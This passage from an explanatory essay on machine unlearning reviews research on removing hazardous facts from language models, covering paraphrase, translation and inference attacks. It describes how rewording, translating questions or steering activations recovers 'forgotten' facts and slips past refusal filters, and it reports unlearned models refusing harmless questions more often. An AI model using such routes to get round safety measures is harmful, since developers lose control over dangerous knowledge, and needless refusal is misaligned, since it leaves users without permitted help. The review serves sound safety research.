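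For the second set, they trained a further model to search for questions that the altered model would fail, including ones on unrelated topics. Up to 98.7% of the answers to these questions scored 1. This figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer, because the search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers. The first set gives a fairer idea of the damage close to the forbidden topic.

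Zhang and colleagues found much less collateral loss. They wrote 100 harmless questions related to what their models had unlearned, and Llama still gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. The two papers used different unlearning methods, training data and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, and the amount of collateral loss evidently varies a great deal. After Zhang and colleagues' unlearning, however, Llama refused 29.6% of a set of harmless questions that merely sounded suspicious, up from 4%.

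Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the holes. Training an altered model on the questions it had failed restored good answers, but also some harmful ones. In one version, 90% of answers to the original harmful requests were harmful again. They then added the failed questions to the material the model should retain and repeated the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers at zero, but each round opened new holes, and after three rounds more than 90% of the answers in a fresh search still got a 1.

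A defender of the proposition-centred definition can fairly say that these are faults in the methods. The rule forbids only the vault code, so a method that also removes knowledge of what a bank is removes far more than the rule requires. But some facts are both dangerous and useful, and more precise removal will not help with those. Li and colleagues suggest reserving the original model for approved users.

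Barez and colleagues point out that a model may need dangerous facts to behave safely, a difficulty this arrangement doesn't solve. A model that no longer holds the details of a common security flaw can't explain to an attacker how to exploit it, but it may also fail to detect the same flaw in software it writes for a customer.

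## Rewording and translation

A proposition is what a sentence means, so a ban on a proposition covers every way of stating it. "The vault code is 7481" and "Le code du coffre est 7481" are different strings that state the same proposition. A model that must not hold that proposition breaks the rule if it can produce either string.

As a rough test, two sentences express the same proposition if each implies the other. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, marked answers this way, using a separate model to judge whether the reply and the correct answer implied each other. The handbook's statement that the code is the founding year reversed would fail this test against "the code is 7481", because it implies that number only when combined with the founding year.

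A list of forbidden strings or requests doesn't extend to rewordings or translations, because each entry covers only one string. Listing a single question in 25 wordings in each of 174 languages would take 4,350 entries, and someone could still think of a 26th wording.

Whether methods that claim to remove facts really work across wordings and languages is a separate question, which researchers have to test.

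### Authors who don't exist

Most of these tests use TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City and won the Prix Goncourt. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, choose 1%, 5% or 10% of them as the forget set, apply an unlearning method and ask the questions again. They also ask about the remaining authors, to see what else the model has lost.

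Nobody is harmed if a model reveals where Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, was born, so researchers can publish the questions, the answers and every failure. The model can't have learned about invented authors in pre-training, so researchers know exactly which wordings and languages it learned each fact in. They can also train a comparison model without the forget set.

The usual score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length:

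P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

Here q is the question, a is the answer and |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. A score near 1 means the model can recite the answer almost word for word.

TOFU is easier than the real problem in some ways, because its facts come in neat question-and-answer pairs and the model learns them in a short round of extra training. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that facts from pre-training may respond differently.

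### Changing the wording

*SAUL* (2026) proposes an unlearning method and tests it with reworded TOFU questions. Each reworded question must keep the original's meaning and correct answer, use a different sentence structure, and repeat no more than three consecutive words from the original.

Some methods do well on tests of this kind. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method keeps recall of the forgotten facts near zero on TOFU's official paraphrases. The paper points out that a model that gives an empty reply to the original question might still answer a reworded one, so the empty reply doesn't show that the fact is gone. Even empty replies to every wording wouldn't fully show that the model has lost the fact.

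*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that intervenes while the model is running, without changing its weights. A gate compares each question with the forget set using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Developers train embedding models to give paraphrases similar numbers, so the gate should treat a question and its paraphrase alike. In a test on a small model, original and reworded questions produced identical results, although the facts were presumably still in the weights.

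Other methods are less consistent. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 25 types of paraphrase. One example is an English question, worded in two ways, about the name of an invented author born in Baku on a certain date. After unlearning, the correct answer still had a probability of 0.83 with one wording and 0.62 with the other.

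Averaging scores across wordings can hide differences between them. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead uses the highest score from a set of paraphrases. This suits a ban much better, though it still covers only the paraphrases the researchers thought of.

How well a model recalls a fact in a new wording can also depend on how many wordings it learned the fact from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same facts in either one wording or three, using TOFU and a set of facts about invented families, such as that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. A Llama 2 model that saw each family fact in one wording gave the right completion a probability of 0.95 in that wording but 0.47 in a new one. With three wordings, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68.

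Wu and colleagues then applied two unlearning algorithms, each with three kinds of forget set, to four combinations of model and dataset. Using wordings the model had never seen, they measured how much of the target facts it lost compared with the facts it should keep. In 44 of 48 comparisons, the model that had learned several wordings did at least as well as the one that had learned a single wording. The comparisons apply two related scores to 24 pairs of experiments, so they aren't independent, and many gains were small. The direction is still interesting, because one might expect a more thoroughly learned fact to be harder to remove. Perhaps a model that sees only one wording partly memorizes a string, while several wordings push it towards a common representation that unlearning can target.

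In the same experiments, when Wu and colleagues taught the family facts in short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, unlearning often removed both at nearly the same rate. The same could happen with real documents, because a scientific paper with one dangerous paragraph is more like those biographies than like a list of questions and answers.

### A filter that fails in translation

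Translation is usually a harder test than paraphrase. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, compared two filters that refuse questions about forgotten TOFU authors. One was a guardrail, a simple classifier trained on labelled questions to tell the forget set from the rest, using a language model's internal representation of each question. The other was their own system, ICCU, which groups the forgotten questions by subject and has a language model write a refusal rule for each group. ICCU uses multilingual embeddings to find the groups nearest each incoming request. If the request is close enough, a language model uses those groups' rules to decide whether to refuse.

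| Questions about forgotten authors | Refused by guardrail classifier | Refused by ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100% | 93% |
| Reworded English | 92% | 94% |
| Translated into three other languages | 11–49% | 93–95% |

These figures are for the largest forget set, 10% of the authors. The guardrail classifier worked on reworded English questions but missed most of the translated ones. ICCU stayed stable and wrongly refused at most 5% of questions about the other authors. Pan and Wang attribute this stability to the multilingual embeddings, which place a question and its translation close together.

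A rule about requests can still work on translated requests if the filter compares meanings well enough. But like other filters, ICCU leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, as Pan and Wang acknowledge.

### Forgetting in one language

Methods that change the weights have worked less well under translation than ICCU did. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into nine other languages and taught every fact in all ten to Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights. They then made it unlearn the facts about two authors in a single language. Their main method, GradDiff, adjusts the weights to make the forgotten answers less probable and the retained answers more probable. The table shows the probability of the correct answer when they applied GradDiff in English.

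| Language of question and answer | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | Model that never learned these authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

After this treatment, the model invented a different award for Al-Kuwaiti when asked in English, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. The result also misses the data-centred target, which is to match a model that never learned the answer. The treated model assigns the right answer a lower probability than that model would in English, and a much higher one in the other languages.

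NPO, a gentler method that trains the model to avoid the forgotten answers, had less effect in other languages. After unlearning in English, the probability was still 0.68 in French and 0.96 in Hindi.

Forgetting also spread unevenly between languages. With a variant of GradDiff, unlearning in English left Russian answers at 38% of their earlier probability, while unlearning in Russian left English answers at 20%. Farashah and colleagues found that forgetting tended to spread further between languages with similar grammar, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so this similarity accounts for about an eighth to a sixth of the variation.

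They got a different result with stereotypes about nationalities. Training the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a stereotype reduced stereotyped answers in every language tested. The model learned a general habit, which may carry over to other languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact.

### Scoring a fact across languages

If researchers score each language separately, a model can appear to have unlearned a fact in English while still giving it in French. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a piece of knowledge as a single item that includes all its translations, which is close to the proposition-centred definition. They invented 200 people, wrote 19 questions about each and translated them, for 3,800 questions in each of ten languages. A Llama 3.1 model learned the facts in eight of the languages and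 then unlearned some of those facts in the same eight. The other two languages, Afrikaans and Spanish, appeared only in the final test.

One of their measures gives each fact a forgetting score:

S = 1 − (1/|L|) × Σ SE(l), summed over every language l in L

L is the set of languages, |L| is its size, and SE(l) is 1 if the model's answer in language l has the right meaning and 0 otherwise. Hwang and colleagues then check how well S separates the facts the model should forget from those it should keep. They also have a version of S that uses probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. With NPO and a forget set of 1%, that version scored 0.99 in the eight training languages and 0.70 in the two unseen languages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

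The average in S is a poor fit for a dangerous fact. A model that reveals the vault code in one language out of ten would score 0.9, which looks like near-complete forgetting, but a burglar could still use that language. Their second measure is more useful here. It takes the facts that the model gets wrong in one language and asks what share of them it gets right in another:

ps(l₁, l₂) = (facts wrong in l₁ but right in l₂) / (facts wrong in l₁)

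Across the eight training languages, the share averaged 15% with a forget set of 1%, 37% with 3% and 31% with 5%. These facts survived somewhere even though the model had unlearned them in all eight languages. The shares were lower for the two unseen languages, at 10% to 15%, but the model had never been trained directly on the facts in those languages and probably knew fewer of them to begin with.

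### 174 languages

Skow and colleagues tested far more languages. Their benchmark covers 174 pairs of language and script, and draws on TOFU and a second collection that includes invented biographies and stories. For each of three model families, they trained a separate copy on the material in each of 27 languages, which made 81 models. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model in the language used to train it on the material. To compare the methods fairly, they stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of what the model had gained in that language.

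They also varied the languages of the question and the answer separately. The first row of the table shows how much the probability of the correct answer rose after the model learned the facts. The other rows show how much of that gain each method removed, compared with a model that had never learned the facts. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and RMU is the method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text.

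| | Question and answer in the taught language | Question in another language, answer in the taught one | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from learning | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Removed by SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| Removed by GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% |
| Removed by RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% |

Results for individual languages varied widely around the averages. RMU removed at least 90% of the gain in only 18% of the other languages, and in the worst one it left 75% in place. But the gain averaged only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language, so a large remaining percentage can be a small absolute amount. GradDiff's 111% means that it pushed the correct answer below its level in a model that had never learned it, which suggests that the GradDiff model was avoiding the answer.

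Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language, an obvious remedy, did more damage to the facts the model should keep and to its writing in several languages. They therefore developed a way to choose a few languages by measuring how similarly the model represents the same harmless text in each. Choosing three of six languages this way reduced the remaining access to forgotten facts in the other three by 8% to 27%, compared with an average choice of three. Even so, when the models wrote out answers in all six languages, they fully revealed the forgotten fact about a quarter of the time.

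### One fact or several copies

There are two ways to explain why forgetting carries over so poorly. The model may store a fact once, where questions in any language can reach it, and unlearning may suppress only some of the ways to retrieve it. Alternatively, the model may store a separate copy for each language, and unlearning may damage one copy and leave the rest.

*Multilingual Amnesia* can't easily distinguish these explanations, because Farashah and colleagues taught the model every fact in all ten languages. The model could have stored a separate copy of each fact for each language.

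Xiang and colleagues taught each model the TOFU facts in only one language (English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish). Their Qwen model, taught in English, scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors it would later unlearn, but only 10 to 15 in the other languages. When they asked in German and told the model to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently use what it had learned in English to understand and answer German questions, and mostly had trouble producing the answer in German.

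Some unlearning results also suggested that models don't keep a separate copy of a fact for each language. A model taught in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and only 11 on English ones, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. If the copies were separate, there would have been almost no English copy to damage, and the Turkish one should have survived. But when the model had learned the facts in Chinese, unlearning in any other language barely changed its Chinese score.

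The study also found direct evidence of suppression. Unlearning changed the model's internal activity mainly in the later layers, where the model turns a meaning into words, and left the early and middle layers much the same. By altering this activity while the model ran, without retraining it or supplying the answers, Xiang and colleagues recovered about half of the forgotten knowledge from Qwen and 90% from Gemma, a second model. These figures are upper limits, because they tuned the intervention on the forgotten questions. An adjustment worked out from English questions also recovered some of the facts in the other languages. The main unlearning method also trained the model to say that it didn't know, which makes suppression unsurprising, although two other methods gave similar results.

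An experiment by Skow and colleagues is hard to explain if a model stores one copy of each fact per language. They applied unlearning with Hindi questions written in Latin letters and answers in the usual Hindi script. For a question about one invented author, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to almost zero when they asked in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when they asked in the usual script. The language and the answer were the same in both cases, so unlearning seems to have blocked one way of asking.

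*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also argues for a shared store of facts. It found that forgetting often spreads partly to untargeted languages, and spreads further when Hindi or Chinese is written in Latin letters. This is weaker evidence, because separate copies of the facts that overlap a little in the weights could also produce partial spread.

The best evidence for copies comes from controlling a model's training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text with every mention of the facts' subjects removed. In the strictest test, the model showed very little sign of transferring the English facts to Persian. Some apparent transfer between languages may therefore come from documents in the second language that mention the same subjects. However, Xiang and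 colleagues' models also did badly in new languages until they could reply in the language they had learned from, so a poor result in Persian doesn't prove that the model couldn't access the English fact.

*Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier research showing that even when a model gives the same fact in two languages, it has often stored the fact twice. That is plausible for facts that appear widely online in many languages. An obscure fact that appeared in the training data only in English is more likely to be stored once, and the model may not be able to retrieve it in other languages.

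Each explanation is therefore probably right for some facts, depending on how the model learned them. Suppression is better supported when researchers taught the model a fact in only one language, because they know it never saw a second version. Copies are more likely when training covered the same fact many times in different languages.

A model breaks a rule against holding a harmful fact whether it stores separate copies of the fact in different languages or a single copy that unlearning has only suppressed, but the remedies differ. If it stores separate copies, a developer has to find and remove each one, and a pre-training filter that removes only English documents containing the fact will still let the model learn it from Persian ones. If it stores a single suppressed copy, unlearning in more languages will make the fact harder to retrieve but won't remove it.

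## Harmful conclusions from harmless parts

Even if a developer removes every copy of a fact, in every language, the model may still be able to work it out. In the vault example, the handbook hints that the code is the founding year reversed, and the brochure gives that year as 1847, so the model could work out that the code is 7481.

An input-centred rule applies to requests, so it can forbid asking how the handbook describes the code, but any customer might ask when the bank opened. Output-centred rules about strings or meanings permit both the hint and the year, since neither is the code. A rule about effects has to forbid whichever answer completes the pair, so "1847" is harmful only when given to someone who has read the handbook. A filter that reads the whole conversation can't identify such a person if they saw the handbook elsewhere.

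A data-centred rule that names only the memo allows the inference, as long as the model makes it about as often as a retrained model would. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who claims to have removed a document's influence should test what the model can derive, as well as whether it repeats the document. If a proposition-centred rule forbids only holding the code, the developer can leave the handbook and the brochure alone. If it also forbids being able to deduce the code, the developer must also remove something the deduction depends on.

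### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave the stricter version of the rule a formal definition. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), and connect facts with rules such as this one:

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. An unlearning method deeply unlearns a fact k if

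k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

- K is the set of facts the model held beforehand.
- U is the set of facts the method removed, so K ∖ U is what remains.
- R is the set of rules.
- Ω is the deductive closure, the smallest set that contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules, however many steps it takes.

Suppose a model holds that Camila's child is Wyatt, that her husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. The developer wants it to forget the first fact, the target. Removing only the target is superficial unlearning, because the model can still deduce it from the other two facts. Removing all three is deep unlearning, but it removes more than necessary. Minimal deep unlearning removes a set of facts such that restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again. Here, that means removing the target and either the fact about Camila's husband or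 the fact about Wyatt's father.

The bank has a similar choice. It can remove the code and the hint, or the code and the founding year. Both sets are minimal, so the definition allows either. The bank would rather remove the hint, because customers ask about the founding year and nobody needs the hint.

Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

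Recall = max |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|, over all minimal sets U\*

In the Flores example, superficial unlearning removes one of two facts, so its recall is 0.5. If recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model keeps.

To test existing methods, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four models on the facts, the largest with 8 billion weights, and applied four unlearning methods to 55 family facts, one at a time. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri later used the same families to study rewording.

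No method averaged 0.8 or more on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the target less probable, gave the best result. On Llama 2, accuracy was 0.77 when recall reached 0.8, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its other facts in forgetting one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss. Deep unlearning was harder partly because some targets required removing more than ten facts.

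These experiments used small models and early methods, and invented families are unusually tidy. Wu and colleagues considered using real facts but found the available collections too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but didn't list B as a neighbour of A.

### When the inference is only probable

Even the rule about husbands and fathers isn't strictly valid, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Most real inferences are also likely rather than certain. Someone who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions is probably its chief executive, but no rule guarantees it.

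Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the fixed rules with a judge. Their definition says that a method achieves γ-knowledge unlearning of a fact e if

f(G, e) ≤ γ

G is the network of facts the altered model retains, with the model's confidence in each. The function f measures an adversary's ability to infer e from G, and γ (gamma) is how much of that ability the developer will tolerate. For example, a model might lose the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retain the facts that its summit has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

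They used five unlearning methods to try to remove 200 real facts from each of two models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then collected the related facts each model retained and had a stronger model, o4-mini, rate from 0 to 5 how confidently the target fact could be inferred from them. In most cases, unlearning measured this way was at least 20% less effective than when they tested the target fact alone. Some of these drops were small in absolute terms, such as from 0.027 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 means the judge could no longer infer any of the targets. But in one of the more successful runs, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.53.

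One model lost most of its confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still contained the facts that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. These facts don't prove who the architect was, but the judge guessed correctly from them.

### Six kinds of reasoning

Wu and colleagues ask whether the forgotten fact can be inferred from the remaining ones. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions that test whether the model still uses a forgotten fact to work out another. For example, if a model is supposed to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" has probably used the forgotten fact, though it could have guessed from the name.

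Earlier tests mostly used chains like this one. Qian and colleagues added five other forms of reasoning and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They scored each method by forget quality, the percentage of the model's original accuracy that unlearning removed. The table shows the results for two methods on Llama 3.1. The task vector method subtracts from the weights the change that extra training on the forget set would produce. Attention shifting makes the model attend less to important words in the forget set.

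| Question | Reasoning needed | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | A leads to B, and B leads to C | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Rule and case | Apply a general rule to one case | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Two names | Carry a fact from one name for a thing to another | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Joint conditions | Find what satisfies two conditions | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | Rule out the alternatives | 34.9 | 71.0 |
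| Backwards | Reject a claim because its consequence is false | 27.6 | −43.9 |

A tester who used only direct questions and chains would conclude that the task vector method removed about 60% of the model's accuracy, but it removed less than half that on backwards questions. The negative scores for attention shifting mean that the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning.

A high score in the table doesn't always mean that the model has forgotten the fact. After attention shifting, the model did almost as well as before on direct questions but lost 71% of its accuracy on elimination questions. It evidently still held most of the facts but had become worse at that kind of reasoning, or at least at that kind of question. Another method, PALU, reached a forget quality of 93% with Llama on a set of real-world facts, but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. RMU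 preserved 99% of the reasoning score but made the model forget little. Qian and colleagues found no method that made the model forget thoroughly, resisted attempts to recover the facts and also preserved reasoning.

### Cutting the supporting facts

If removing the target isn't enough, a developer can also remove some of the facts that support it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to choose them. It defines a supporting path as a chain of facts that implies the target, and a path's strength as the model's lowest confidence in any fact in the chain. Deep unlearning requires both the model's confidence in the target and the strength of every supporting path to fall to a chosen threshold or below.

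Their system searches for paths that might support the target by questioning the model and by reading related names from its internal activity. It discards the paths that don't support the target, then finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining path. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that confidently held facts are more worth keeping. In the vault example, this would probably remove the obscure hint and keep the founding year.

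Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, such as family relationships that follow from others. They used Qwen3.5, with 27 billion weights, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion. The table shows their results with NPO, which trains a model to avoid the forgotten answers. "Forgetting" measures how much the supporting paths weakened on average, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete disruption). "Nearby facts" is the share of answers about related but irrelevant facts that stayed the same.

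| Facts to remove | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.79 | 89% | 0.57 | 90% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 65% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% |

Gemma's perfect forgetting score is meaningless because the model also scored zero on a reasoning test and seems to have stopped working. The minimum cut was much less destructive. On Gemma, it improved forgetting without changing more of the nearby answers than target-only unlearning did, although the reasoning score fell from 0.75 to 0.71. On Qwen, it also improved forgetting, but retention of nearby facts fell by 11 percentage points.

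The average scores make the result look safer than it is. A target scores 0.95 if the method breaks 19 of its 20 supporting paths, but the one remaining path is enough to deduce it. The method also can't break paths that its search missed. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, covering 93% of the targets, while a map of the facts in the books yielded 2,794 paths, covering all the targets. Nobody is likely to have such a complete map of a hazardous science.

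Longer lists of targets were also harder to forget. On Qwen, the forgetting score averaged 0.99 across five methods for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The biology part of the WMDP test alone has 1,273 questions.

### Lessons from databases

Database researchers have studied the same problem with answers since at least 1983. Their approach, controlled query evaluation, filters a database's answers so users can't deduce a secret from them. Secrecy law has a related rule for compilations, which can be more sensitive than any of their parts.

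*Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) states the condition as

O ∪ Th ⊭ P(a)

O is the background rules that all users have, Th is everything a user could learn by asking any number of questions, and P(a) is the protected fact. The symbol ⊭ means "does not imply". This is the deep unlearning condition applied to the system's answers instead of what it stores.

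A system can often block a harmful conclusion in more than one way. Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, give the example of a company that shares data with an advertiser but doesn't want the advertiser to identify anyone. A name and a date of birth together would identify a person, so the system can reveal either but not both. Neither choice is better in general. Cima and colleagues avoid choosing by giving only the answers that every best possible filter would give, which here means withholding both the name and the date.

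Cima and colleagues also show that a badly stated secret can forbid too much. A hospital may want to hide who its patients are. Older rules could only protect whole statements, so the nearest available rule hid whether the hospital had any patients at all, though nobody would believe it had none. Cima and colleagues' rules can hide who has been admitted without hiding that somebody has.

A database has an advantage over a language model because its facts and rules are all written down. Even so, Cima and colleagues prove that working out the safe answers is computationally hard in general, and they give an efficient method only for rules that don't form a cycle.

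### Measuring what answers give away

A language model has no such list, and its answers often make a conclusion more likely without implying it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure how far a series of answers changes a reader's beliefs. For a forbidden question q with the correct answer a\*, the leakage is

p(a\* | h, q) × log [p(a\* | h, q) / p(a\* | q)]

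Here h is the series of questions and answers, p(a\* | q) is the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer beforehand, and p(a\* | h, q) is the probability afterwards. The logarithm measures the proportional increase in belief, so it is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final probability so that the second rise counts as more serious.

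Suppose a burglar starts with no idea of the vault code and thinks the bank could have opened in any of 200 years. With logarithms to base 2, which give the leakage in bits, the figures are:

| What the burglar learns | Probability given to 7481 | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The founding year | 0.0001 | 0 |
| The hint | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Both | 1 | 13.3 |

A reader can combine permitted answers to reach a forbidden conclusion, so a filter that judges each answer correctly can still fail. *LLM Censorship* describes a different limit, which is the difficulty of judging even a single answer by its meaning.

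Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit on leakage for the whole series. A filter satisfies their (k, ε) criterion for a forbidden question if

expected leakage ≤ ε, for every p in Φ and every choice of k questions

The expected leakage adds up the leakage towards every forbidden answer, averaged over the filter's possible responses because the filter can respond at random. Φ (phi) is the set of starting beliefs that the provider wants to guard against, and ε is the most leakage the provider will accept. The criterion doesn't count it as a failure if a reader becomes confident in a harmless answer, even a wrong one.

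Because checking every possible series of questions would be impractical, they also prove a bound based on single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers to separate questions leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. This term is zero when the answers are independent, given the reader's starting beliefs, but it can be large when they aren't. In the vault example, the year and the hint leak a total of 0.03 bits to this burglar if judged separately, but 13.3 bits if judged together.

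### The cost to other users

The criterion limits how useful the model can be. Glukhov and colleagues measure usefulness as the information an honest user gains about their own question. They prove that it can't exceed the sum of three amounts:

- the permitted leakage, ε
- whatever part of the honest question would still be open to someone who had the beliefs of a possible adversary about the forbidden one
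- what the model's reply reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question

The limit is the smallest value of this sum over all the forbidden questions and all the adversaries in Φ. So an honest user can learn a lot about a subject only if it is reasonably separate from every forbidden one.

For example, a student might ask the model for the bank's founding year. If Φ includes a burglar who has read the handbook but doesn't know the year, answering "1847" would leak the whole code to that burglar. The criterion applies to the answer regardless of who asked, so with a small ε the model has to refuse to tell the student the year, even though the bank prints it in its brochure. If the student asks about the opening hours, the model can answer fully, because the hours have nothing to do with the code.

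A provider can reduce this loss of usefulness by leaving well-informed adversaries out of Φ, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful to honest users. They compare the problem to data privacy, where removing names from a dataset often failed to keep people anonymous because others could identify them by combining the remaining details.

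### Whose deductions count?

Each of these definitions refers to somebody's reasoning. Wu and colleagues use a set of rules, Wei and colleagues use a judge, and Glukhov and colleagues use a collection of starting beliefs. *Confidentiality-Preserving Data Publishing for Credulous Users by Extended Abduction* (2011) explicitly includes the reader's knowledge in its definition, both extra facts and extra rules for drawing conclusions. Without a choice of this kind, "everything that follows from the permitted facts" doesn't describe a definite set.

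The choice matters because a reader with background knowledge B can reach every conclusion in the closure Ω(K ∪ B, R), and adding facts to B or rules to R can add conclusions to this set but never remove any. The developer may therefore have to remove a previously permitted fact if the reader is better informed or a stronger reasoner.

If a reader has neither the hint nor the founding year, removing either one from the model is enough to protect the code. If the reader has the brochure, which gives the year, the developer must remove the hint. If the reader has the handbook, which gives the hint, the developer must remove the year. A developer who doesn't know which of these readers will use the model must remove both, so the minimal set for an unknown reader is larger than for any one of them. If a reader has both documents, removing facts from the model can't protect the code.

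Reasoning ability has the same effect. Wei and colleagues compared their AI judge with three PhD students on 50 targets. The scores mostly agreed, but the AI sometimes rated a target as easier to infer, often because the students had trouble finding every route through 50 to 100 related facts. In other cases the AI missed a chain that the students found. Whether a network of facts passes can therefore depend on the judge, and a set that is safe today may become unsafe when a better model reads it.

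Mathematics is the extreme case, because every theorem follows from the axioms. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes removing a theorem from a model along with its "forget-closure", meaning its paraphrases, the smaller results that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning that reconstruct it. The tester then gives the model only basic axioms and tools and asks it to prove the theorem again. Yang, who hasn't run the test, intends it to show whether AI can make discoveries. A new proof would therefore be a success for Yang, but a failure for a developer trying to keep the theorem out of the model's reach. The developer could then only remove the axioms or the ability to reason, and a model lacking either would be useless for mathematics.

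AI systems have already reached new conclusions that people want to restrict. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that tests of the companies' unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they existed before the models found them. Until then, a developer could have removed every known attack from the training data without removing these, because no one had listed them.

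As public tools improve, a rule based on capability gain forbids less, while a rule based on deductive closure forbids more because people with better tools can draw more conclusions from the knowledge that remains.

### Why partial barriers still help

A defender of unlearning can reply that the closure is a poor guide to danger. It contains everything that follows in any number of steps, whether the conclusion takes a minute to reach or takes a skilled team a year. Real attackers run out of time, money and patience. Serious harm also usually takes many steps, and a barrier at each step can make the harm much less likely even if no single barrier is very strong.

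Suppose a plan requires ten inferences, and an attacker gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. If unlearning some of the supporting facts reduces 80% to 60%, the chance falls to about 0.6%, making the plan about 18 times less likely to work. Under the strict definition this is no progress, because the conclusion is still in the closure. The graded definitions can reflect it, because Wei and colleagues' γ and Glukhov and colleagues' ε both allow some leakage, and a developer can lower them as methods improve.

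This argument works well for long, difficult projects, especially when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice. It is weaker when the attacker can check each step and try again, because the errors don't compound. It hardly applies to the vault, where the inference needs only two facts and takes a few seconds.

The cryptography case also supports partial barriers. The weaknesses follow from the mathematics, which Anthropic and OpenAI can't change, and the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have still restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and started adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These measures make sense because delay is clearly valuable here. Both companies plan to move their own systems to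 newer cryptography without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027, so for those systems the barrier only has to last until then. A barrier around knowledge of a dangerous pathogen may have to last much longer, because people can't replace human biology as they can a cryptographic standard.

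## How export-control and secrecy law define the thing controlled

Governments restricted technical information long before language models existed, and they had to define it well enough to prosecute people for passing it on. Their laws mostly apply regardless of how a document is worded, and some address secrets that a person could assemble from public information.

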